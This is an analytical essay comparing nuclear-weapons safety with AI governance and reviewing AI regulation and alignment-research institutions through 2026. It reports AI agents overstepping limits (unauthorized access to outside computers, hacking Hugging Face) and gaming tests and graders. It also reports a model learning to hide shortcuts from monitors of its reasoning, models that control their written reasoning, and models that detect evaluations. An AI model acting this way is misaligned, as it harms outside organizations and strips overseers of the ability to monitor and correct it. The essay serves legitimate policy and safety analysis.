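In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied how the American military handled its nuclear weapons and compared two theories of how organizations manage dangerous technology. High-reliability theory, which grew out of research on aircraft carriers and air traffic control, holds that organizations can prevent nearly all serious accidents if they have backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to learn from mistakes. Normal-accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that accidents are inevitable in the long run if a system's parts interact in ways nobody fully understands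 and problems spread too fast for anyone to stop them.

The arsenal was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because it had an apparently excellent safety record. No American weapon had exploded by accident, and no false alarm had started a war. But Sagan found a long series of close calls through military archives and interviews. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

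Sagan also found that backup systems could create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar in Greenland so its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In 1968 one of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and its backup, just as they would in a real attack.

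The military also did not learn reliably from its mistakes. In October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba because someone was running a tape of a simulated attack. In 1979, exercise data again appeared on live warning screens, this time showing a massive Soviet strike. Sagan found that officers often had reasons to hide or play down such incidents, since a full report might damage their careers or their unit's reputation.

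Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured normal-accident theory. A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that something always stopped the disaster, and that people such as Petrov used the kind of judgement the theory recommends. But it is hard to credit good design when avoiding disaster depended on an officer reaching the runway in time. Sagan's findings are also discouraging for AI companies, because the military had strict discipline and no commercial rivals, and it still failed to report and learn from many of its mistakes.

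### How far bombs resemble AI

The nuclear record is most relevant to restraint, because it shows what rival powers will agree to when a technology could destroy them. Each nuclear power had a strong reason not to attack first, whatever it thought of its rival, because it could expect to be hit back within hours. AI developers may lack comparable reasons for restraint, since a company that releases a more powerful system can expect to make money.

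Yudkowsky thinks AI differs crucially from nuclear weapons. More capable AI systems keep producing more wealth, and their developers may not know which one will be too dangerous to control. Building more bombs doesn't make a country richer, and everyone knows what action would start a nuclear war. He would be more hopeful about a few great powers controlling AGI if greater capability brought no extra wealth and everyone knew at what point it became dangerous.

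He also points out that bombs depend on scarce materials. Not every country can mine uranium, and the centrifuges that enrich it were frontier technology and hard to build. The powers that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could therefore watch and control uranium and centrifuges. AI depends partly on ideas and software, which are much easier to copy.

One reply is that advanced AI has a bottleneck too. Training the most powerful systems takes huge numbers of specialized chips, nearly all made by a few companies using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Yudkowsky accepts that this narrow supply chain might make control more feasible, but he doubts that the control would last, because better software reduces the hardware a developer needs. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but if the computing power needed for a dangerous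 AI system halved every year, a limit on chips that worked today would have to be about a thousand times stricter in ten years. A country that steals the design of a bomb also still has to find the uranium, whereas a copied model can spread without anyone training it again.

Chip controls could therefore provide more time, and the nuclear record gives some reason to think that the leading powers could cooperate on them. The United States and China might both want to keep other countries from catching up, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. That shared interest would be enough to limit the number of AI developers, but it wouldn't make the two leaders slow down. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are better precedents for slowing down, but they took years to negotiate, allowed each side to keep thousands of warheads, and have now lapsed.

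The nuclear record is almost no help in judging whether researchers will solve technical alignment. Engineers did make nuclear weapons much safer, for example by adding locks that open only with a code, but a misaligned AI could look for ways around its safeguards, which a warhead can't do.

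## Government action on AI since 2023 as evidence

Governments have had several years to respond to AI, and their record is more direct evidence than their responses to a virus or a bomb. In November 2023, Matthew Barnett, who had corrected Yudkowsky's account of Japan earlier that year, argued that events had already refuted what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, which underlies many stories about AI catastrophe. In these stories, society either misses the danger until it is too late or does little about it, unless a few researchers who understand it step in.

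### An inattentive humanity

One of Barnett's examples was a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn about the next few decades. In it, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, an AI tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre, and a medical AI hacks into a large computer cluster. The public forgets each incident as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied that this was implausible because people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more, whereas these incidents would come from a new technology that was getting much more powerful every year.

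Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had held an international summit, Congress had held a hearing on AI risk, and leading scientists had signed a public warning about extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. Barnett expected rules to get stricter as AI improved. He argued that people naturally care about not letting AI kill everyone, that they often plan ahead and listen to experts, and that they would have years to study the risks as systems gradually improved.

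Government inattention was more plausible if AGI arrived suddenly. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement whose program improves itself far beyond human level within weeks or hours. Governments would not regulate such a project because they would not know about it. By 2023, Barnett considered this scenario very unlikely, at least in its literal form.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Barnett that governments wouldn't adopt any system of tests that a deceptive AI couldn't fool. Barnett forecast a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States will require sensible efforts to uncover deception in the most powerful models. Such efforts might include putting a model in a realistic simulation, or altering its internal numbers to make it "drunk" before questioning it. Developers might also use a second model as a lie detector, or make many slightly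 different copies in the hope that an honest one exposes the rest. Barnett didn't think any of these methods was foolproof.

No federal law requires such tests yet, but this is only weak evidence against his prediction. Suppose he was 75% confident that a law would pass within the eleven years, and thought it had the same chance of passing each year if it hadn't already passed. That chance is about 12% a year, so there was a 68% chance of no law in the first three years. Three years without one should lower his confidence to about 64%, before he considers anything that makes a law more likely now than in 2023.

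### What his critics disputed

Some readers accepted Barnett's facts but drew different conclusions. One said that AI safety advocates had worked hard for many of these policies, so the lesson was that advocacy works and people should do more of it. A second reader answered that China had regulated recommendation algorithms and generative AI although fears of extinction had less influence there, and that the European Union had drafted its AI Act before those fears were widespread. This reader accepted that the fears had shaped parts of Biden's order, but concluded that governments are quite willing to regulate AI without them, and Barnett agreed. Someone else pointed out that China's standard for testing models didn't focus on catastrophic risks. The Chinese and European examples therefore show that governments will regulate AI without pressure from safety advocates, but not that they will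 address the danger those advocates worry about.

Another critic worried that nobody at the British summit had considered a moratorium, and complained that people accept a risk of catastrophe from AGI (about 10%) at least a thousand times higher than they would accept from nuclear power. Barnett saw no strong evidence that alignment is hard enough to require a worldwide halt. The two disagreed more about how hard alignment is than about how governments behave.

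Governments can also pay attention to the wrong thing. One account of the summit reported almost no discussion of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, perhaps because the agents of 2023 weren't very good. Barnett had recognized that governments could make mistakes like this. He worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about indifference, and based his advice to advocates on that concern. His example of a bad rule was a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks even when nobody was infringing a copyright.

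These objections suggest grading governments separately on whether they pay attention to the danger, act on it, choose measures that fit the risk, and enforce those measures. Barnett's evidence was mostly about attention and partly about action.

### From Bletchley to the first state laws

Much of the American government's early action was asking companies for promises. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, and the White House (2023) announced eight more in September. Biden's order of 30 October went further by requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and share safety test results. Two days later the British summit opened at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each set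 up a safety institute to test models. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, even OpenAI was calling for governments to license the most powerful systems.

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025, the law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the official code of practice lists loss of control among them. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the law's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

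American policy on AI safety went backwards in 2025. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day in office. At the next major AI summit, in Paris that February, Vice President Vance dismissed what he called hand-wringing about safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain renamed its safety institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) welcomed the shift away from safety in Paris because it considered dangerous AI a remote prospect and thought there was plenty of time to prepare, a judgement that looked badly out of date nine months later.

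Congress nearly stopped the states from acting too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Senators then tried to save the ban by making states' federal broadband money depend on compliance, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the state bills that followed relied less on making companies liable for harm and more on making them publish their safety plans. California enacted one, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted another, the RAISE Act, in December. Large developers must also report serious incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade control or monitoring.

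That is close to the danger in Barnett's forecast, but neither law specifies how companies should test for it. The penalties are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and its strictest rules apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine cannot exceed 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

### Washington's response to Claude Mythos

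In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The Trump administration had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the administration's position after the announcement. In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026).

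The next step was less orderly. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets them. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorizes mandatory licensing.

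Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed something very like a licensing requirement. It told Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, even if that person worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request.

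The controls on Anthropic lasted eighteen days. On 30 June the company announced that the Commerce Department had lifted them, and DW reported that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on a protocol for AI. In July the administration also approved a broad release of GPT-5.6.

This episode supports Barnett more strongly than anything he could cite in 2023. An administration that disliked regulation made a leading American company withdraw its best models before they had caused a disaster, and the company complied within hours. The episode also helps to settle what makes governments act. Safety advocates had little influence on this White House, which reversed its policy when it saw a dangerous capability. But officials could act quickly partly because CAISI already existed, and CAISI began as the safety institute that advocates supported under Biden.

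The episode is also evidence of poor judgement. The government didn't publish its order to Anthropic, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Restricting a model by its users' nationality may keep it from foreign spies, but it doesn't stop the model from deceiving American users. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom presumably work on safety. One of Soares's requirements is that governments not flail about in ways that block a good plan, and the order was the kind of blunt action he feared.

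The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects mainly to the lack of rules. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it argues that the president took control of AI releases without explicit authority from Congress, and that companies won't treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. A president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a company he disliked. That last risk is realistic because the administration had been fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Although the think tank is critical of Trump, it accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to create a similar power with limits and judicial review.

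### Promises with dates

The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, AI agents had reportedly cheated on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called these incidents a warning shot. Agents had hardly come up at Bletchley, but they were now the main reason for alarm.

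On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a safety accord with Trump, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as self-regulation. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A few days later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

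On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By the end of the year, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring its models' safety. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that board reviews and standards for controlling models are due in January. The accord has no penalties for missing these dates, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

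### Congress and the voters

Congress has produced many bills but no law on the most advanced AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The main bipartisan effort was the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The dangers covered by the July text include a model evading its developer's control (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

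By December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which is a big change from 2025.

A revised FRONTIER Act from the Democrat Lori Trahan is the mildest proposal and would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her, isn't formally a sponsor of the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the administration's improvised system into law by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. Under both bills, independent organizations would do the testing.

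The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before release and before the companies used them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a system could escape control before any customer sees it. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The draft also has one Republican backer. The critic who wanted a moratorium considered in 2023 could now point to a bill that would give the government power to slow development.

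Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress had passed it in June 2025, its main rules would only now be taking effect, after Mythos, the export controls and a summer of incidents with rogue agents.

Voters appear to want more than Congress has done. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. Hashim and colleagues also report a *Transformer* poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. This suggests incompetence more than indifference, though people who think AI is moving too fast may still care more about prices or jobs when they vote.

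### Talks with China

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that AI should always remain under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement.

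These talks are closer to the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to an arms treaty. A channel for incidents could stop an accident from turning into a war and help each side trust what the other says about its systems, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

### Grading the record

Judged on the four steps, governments have done best at paying attention and worst at enforcement.

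| Step | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | High | Low in Washington, higher in some states | Very high |
| Action | American reporting rule, many promises | American rule revoked, EU rules about to start | EU and Californian rules in force, no federal law |
| Fit to the risk | Partial | Partial | Poor in the June orders, better in the bills |
| Enforcement | Weak | Weak | Strong once, otherwise weak |

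Government attention to AI has followed events, rising after ChatGPT, falling when nothing alarming happened for a while, and rising again after Mythos. Governments similarly lost interest in pandemics soon after the crisis. But both surges of attention to AI came before any catastrophe, so governments have shown more foresight about AI than they did about pandemics before COVID-19.

Whether government action fits the risk is harder to judge because people disagree about the risk. Most of the June executive order concerns hacking, the danger Mythos had made obvious. The order would cover a misaligned system only if that system also did well on tests of hacking ability, as a very capable one probably would. European and Californian rules deal with loss of control more directly, but they mainly require companies to assess the danger and explain what they are doing about it. Nobody knows whether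 that would be enough. Even legally required tests for deception may give false reassurance if a model can detect when developers are testing it.

The government has shown that it can stop a release within hours, but the accord that followed depends on goodwill. Companies will hire their own auditors, who have a commercial reason not to upset their clients. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people shouldn't have to rely on faith in institutions where they could have verifiable evidence. Chips may also be getting past older export controls. At hearings in December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. He said he hadn't known about it. Enforcement matters because chip controls are the most likely basis for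 any agreement to limit AI.

The uneven grades count against a strong common factor. Attention in Washington went from low to very high within months, while enforcement improved much less. The government's general competence can't have changed much between its dismissal of safety in early 2025 and its action against Anthropic in June 2026. The main change was in what officials believed about the danger. This is hopeful, since beliefs can change much faster than institutions, but officials could undo the progress just as fast if they lose interest again.

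### How much pessimists should have changed their minds

In a later discussion, one commenter argued that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT and still hadn't learned enough from the mistake. The commenter thought these people should have become less confident in their detailed personal models of the future, in a sudden takeoff, and in a high probability of doom.

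A pessimist replied that it was too early to tell how right pessimism had been, since governments might still intervene in catastrophically counterproductive ways. The pessimist admitted that they had been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, but said this was mainly because they knew of no policy that would help. Their biggest change of mind was about Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no fire alarm for AGI, which now seemed basically false to them. They therefore resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works when he doesn't back it with an explicit model.

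How much a pessimist should have learned depends on where they expected governments to fail. Suppose two people in 2022 each gave governments a 6% chance of controlling AI adequately. One gave a 20% chance that governments would pay serious attention, and a 30% chance that they would succeed if they did. The other put these chances at 75% and 8%. Once governments pay serious attention, the first person's estimate should rise to 30%, but the second's only to 8%.

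Anyone who expected society to ignore AI until the end was wrong and should now be considerably more hopeful. This evidence weakens Soares's argument less, because more attention makes both help and obstruction more likely. But he also treated the world's ineptitude as stable, and the speed of the reversal in 2026 should make him less sure of that.

Barnett was right that AI would draw attention and that serious action could come before a catastrophe. He was too optimistic in expecting rules to tighten steadily as AI improved. The United States removed its main safety rule in 2025 and didn't replace it for more than a year. Three years after the Bletchley summit, it still has no federal law on the most advanced models.

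### A position outside both camps

In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow. They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended tasks.

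They want to reform institutions, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Governments can build resilience without first deciding whose theory of the danger is correct. Fixing weak software, for example, protects a hospital against both a criminal using AI and an AI acting on its own. The June order already includes some of this work. It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

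People who share Yudkowsky's view of the problem think this isn't enough, because a superintelligent system would find weaknesses nobody had thought to fix. Building resilience also takes time. If organizations are as slow to change as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan believe, they will be slow to adopt new defences as well as new AI, while attackers and rogue systems won't have to wait.

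## How institutions affect progress on technical alignment

Institutions affect progress on technical alignment, even though alignment looks like the requirement for safe AI that depends on them least. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes what is missing as knowledge. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, people have to find those ideas themselves, and institutions affect how many people are looking, which kinds of research earn them jobs and grants, who checks the results, and whether AI companies use what researchers have already learned.

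### People and money

In September 2025 Stephen McAleese, who has surveyed the field, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. Even if the technical group has doubled since then, it is still smaller than the staff of one leading AI company.

Funding is harder to count, because much of it stays inside the companies. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. For comparison, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power. The ratio of 12,500 to one exaggerates the gap, because the $40 million was a single round of grants, and the computing power is for a company's whole business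 and will be used partly for safety experiments. The gap would still be huge after any reasonable correction.

The number of human researchers may soon matter less. According to Calvin's list, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now leads 26% of the company's AI development work. A company could move AI labour to alignment without recruiting or training anyone, so the amount of alignment research would depend more on what the company's managers want.

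More money doesn't guarantee more ideas. In a 2022 comment on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Rob Bensinger wrote that MIRI's scarcest resource was people who could devise promising new approaches. MIRI already intended to make sure that anyone whose idea had any chance of working got funding. Bensinger also wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, because nobody can tell in advance which will work. The field has only a few hundred people, which is too few to do this.

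### Which research is rewarded

Bensinger also complained that nearly all alignment researchers relied on optimistic assumptions in their work, for instance that the first really powerful systems would be safe by default. Such research can produce plenty of results and still be useless if the assumption is false. He preferred projects that would probably fail but would help a great deal if they succeeded. A young researcher who needs a publication by next year has good reason to choose projects that are more likely to succeed but would help less, as does the researcher in Yudkowsky's model who wants citations.

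His criticism assumes MIRI's view of the problem, which many of the people he was criticizing don't share. A newer concern applies whichever view is right. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. If a company rewards its researchers for better scores, they may raise the scores without making the models safer.

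Sometimes no test exists for a risky ability when a developer releases a model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any model available in October 2026. A model with this ability could hide a plan from people who read its reasoning. Nobody knew Gemini 3.1 Pro had the ability when Google released it, because nobody had yet built a test for it.

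Cheng also found no goal for alignment in the public roadmap where Anthropic sets out some of its highest safety priorities. This is weak evidence about how much alignment work the company does, since Anthropic doesn't present the roadmap as complete. But it means outsiders have no published alignment target to hold the company to.

### Who checks the results

A wrong answer about alignment can look right for a long time, so the field depends heavily on honest checking. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that the field most needs much more published evidence. Competitors would benefit too, since they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what each company publishes.

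Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spells out an argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The first step is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do much in secret. Later steps address whether the models have harmful aims and whether monitoring would catch them.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic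 left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capabilities are poor long-term protection, because every company is trying to remove the limits. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow. If the conclusion depends mostly on the first step, it could stop being true with the next model, and the methods might not reveal the change.

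METR's checks have limits of their own. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic was less open about how much AI is speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

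Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR shares a building with some AI companies' staff, and by its own account some of its employees have strong social ties to people at those companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take away any power METR has over it. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its reviews have been critical enough to show that it doesn't simply approve whatever it is given.

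Even a weak outside check can uncover mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR then noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it did so because METR was going to look at the transcripts.

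People also disagree about what these incidents were evidence of. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

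In a larger incident at OpenAI, hundreds of the company's agents reached the internet and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Many safety researchers saw the incident as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between that view and the view of security experts. The remedy depends on the diagnosis, because better-run companies can fix a faulty setup with existing methods, while correcting a model's willingness to do harm may require new research.

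### Known precautions under pressure

Safety discoveries are useful only if companies act on them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan from April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues warned that if developers use a monitor's findings to train a model, the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Eighteen months later, Dragan and Popa (2026), two of that paper's many authors, described almost exactly this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. They report that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the model was improving. According to a passage of Google's safety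 report quoted by Cheng, this was a small training run and not part of any production model. In a similar run without direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

Google already knew the rule it broke, so this was an organizational failure more than a scientific one. The company also noticed the mistake, measured its effects and told its competitors, as a competent institution should, but companies can report only the errors they find.

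Anthropic has made similar mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews lapses covered in the company's August report. Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring. METR's questions during an earlier review had already helped the company notice internal miscommunication about how its training might make written reasoning harder to monitor. Two of the most safety-conscious companies therefore failed to follow the same precaution reliably.

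Accidents like these show how carefully companies work, but not whether they would knowingly skip a precaution to keep up with a rival. The evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility, but he also lists costly safety measures, including strict filters against biological weapons and a delay in releasing Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some training in 2026 after their models misbehaved.

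In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published safety grades that a panel of outside experts gave eight AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. None scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The grades are a year old and depend partly on how much each company publishes, so a secretive company could be safer than its grade suggests. The wide range is still informative, because all eight companies could read the same research.

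*Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, by a physicist who used to work alongside people building missile guidance systems, draws a harsher comparison. It responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who argued that AI safety researchers should adopt practices from other engineering fields. The essay partly agrees with him, but argues that his point is an indictment of OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI, not of the safety researchers.

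### Six dimensions of an adequate project

In an essay on operational adequacy that he drafted in 2017, Yudkowsky tried to define how good an AI project would have to be. MIRI thought humanity's most likely route to survival was a project that met a demanding set of conditions and had a large enough lead to spend a long time on safety. The table gives his six dimensions, with examples of what each might require of a company now.

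| Dimension | What it means | What it might look like today |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Leaders would put safety before winning, and can make that decision stick | The chief executive cancels a training run while a rival is a month ahead, and the board agrees |
| Research closure | The project can keep dangerous discoveries to itself | Only the staff who need a new training method know how it works |
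| Strong operational security | Outsiders can't steal the project's work | A foreign intelligence service can't quietly copy the model, and the model can't reach the internet by accident |
| Commitment to the common good | The project would use AGI for everyone's benefit | Binding rules stop founders, investors or one government from taking control of it |
| Alignment mindset | Staff look for reasons why a system might be unsafe and make alignment a priority | Researchers win promotion by finding holes in the company's own safety argument |
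| Requisite resources | The project has the people, money and computing power to stay ahead | It can spend a year on safety and still be in front |

In 2017 MIRI believed that no project met all its conditions, and it is hard to name one that does now. Leading companies have far more money and computing power than anyone had then, but they release competing models within weeks of each other, so none has a year to spare. Anthropic concedes a failure of operational security in its account of its incidents. Its disclosures do show some of the alignment mindset, since a company that didn't look for its own mistakes would have had much less to disclose.

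The field's needs for secrecy and openness also conflict. Yudkowsky wants a project to keep its research secret so that reckless developers can't copy it, while Cotra wants evidence published so that outsiders can judge it. Anthropic gave a reason similar to Yudkowsky's when it redacted METR's findings. A competent company would publish what helps others make AI safer and withhold what only helps them make it more powerful, but much of the evidence helps with both. The company also has a commercial interest in saying that information is too dangerous to share.

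MIRI's further condition was that developers understand how their system solves problems well enough to account for all of the important computation inside it. That requires scientific progress, which even a perfectly run company might not make.

### Good science in bad institutions

Scientists have often made great discoveries with little help from their institutions. The University of Pennsylvania demoted the biochemist Katalin Karikó in 1995 after she failed to win grants for her research on mRNA. Ten years later, she and Drew Weissman published the discovery that made mRNA vaccines practical, and in 2023 they won a Nobel Prize. Her story is good evidence that a small group can succeed in a system that rewards the wrong things. But the vaccines took another fifteen years and a pandemic to reach the public, so institutions still controlled when people benefited.

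The Soviet Union is a more revealing case, because the same government had both excellent and ruined sciences. Its mathematicians were among the best in the world. Its geneticists lost their jobs, and some their lives, because Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed. A mathematician can check a proof with pencil and paper, but checking a claim about crops requires honest field trials, which Lysenko's allies controlled. Alignment research today is more like the crop trials than the proofs, since companies own the most advanced models, run most of the tests and decide what outsiders may see. If somebody finds an alignment method and a proof that it works, the field will depend much less on institutions.

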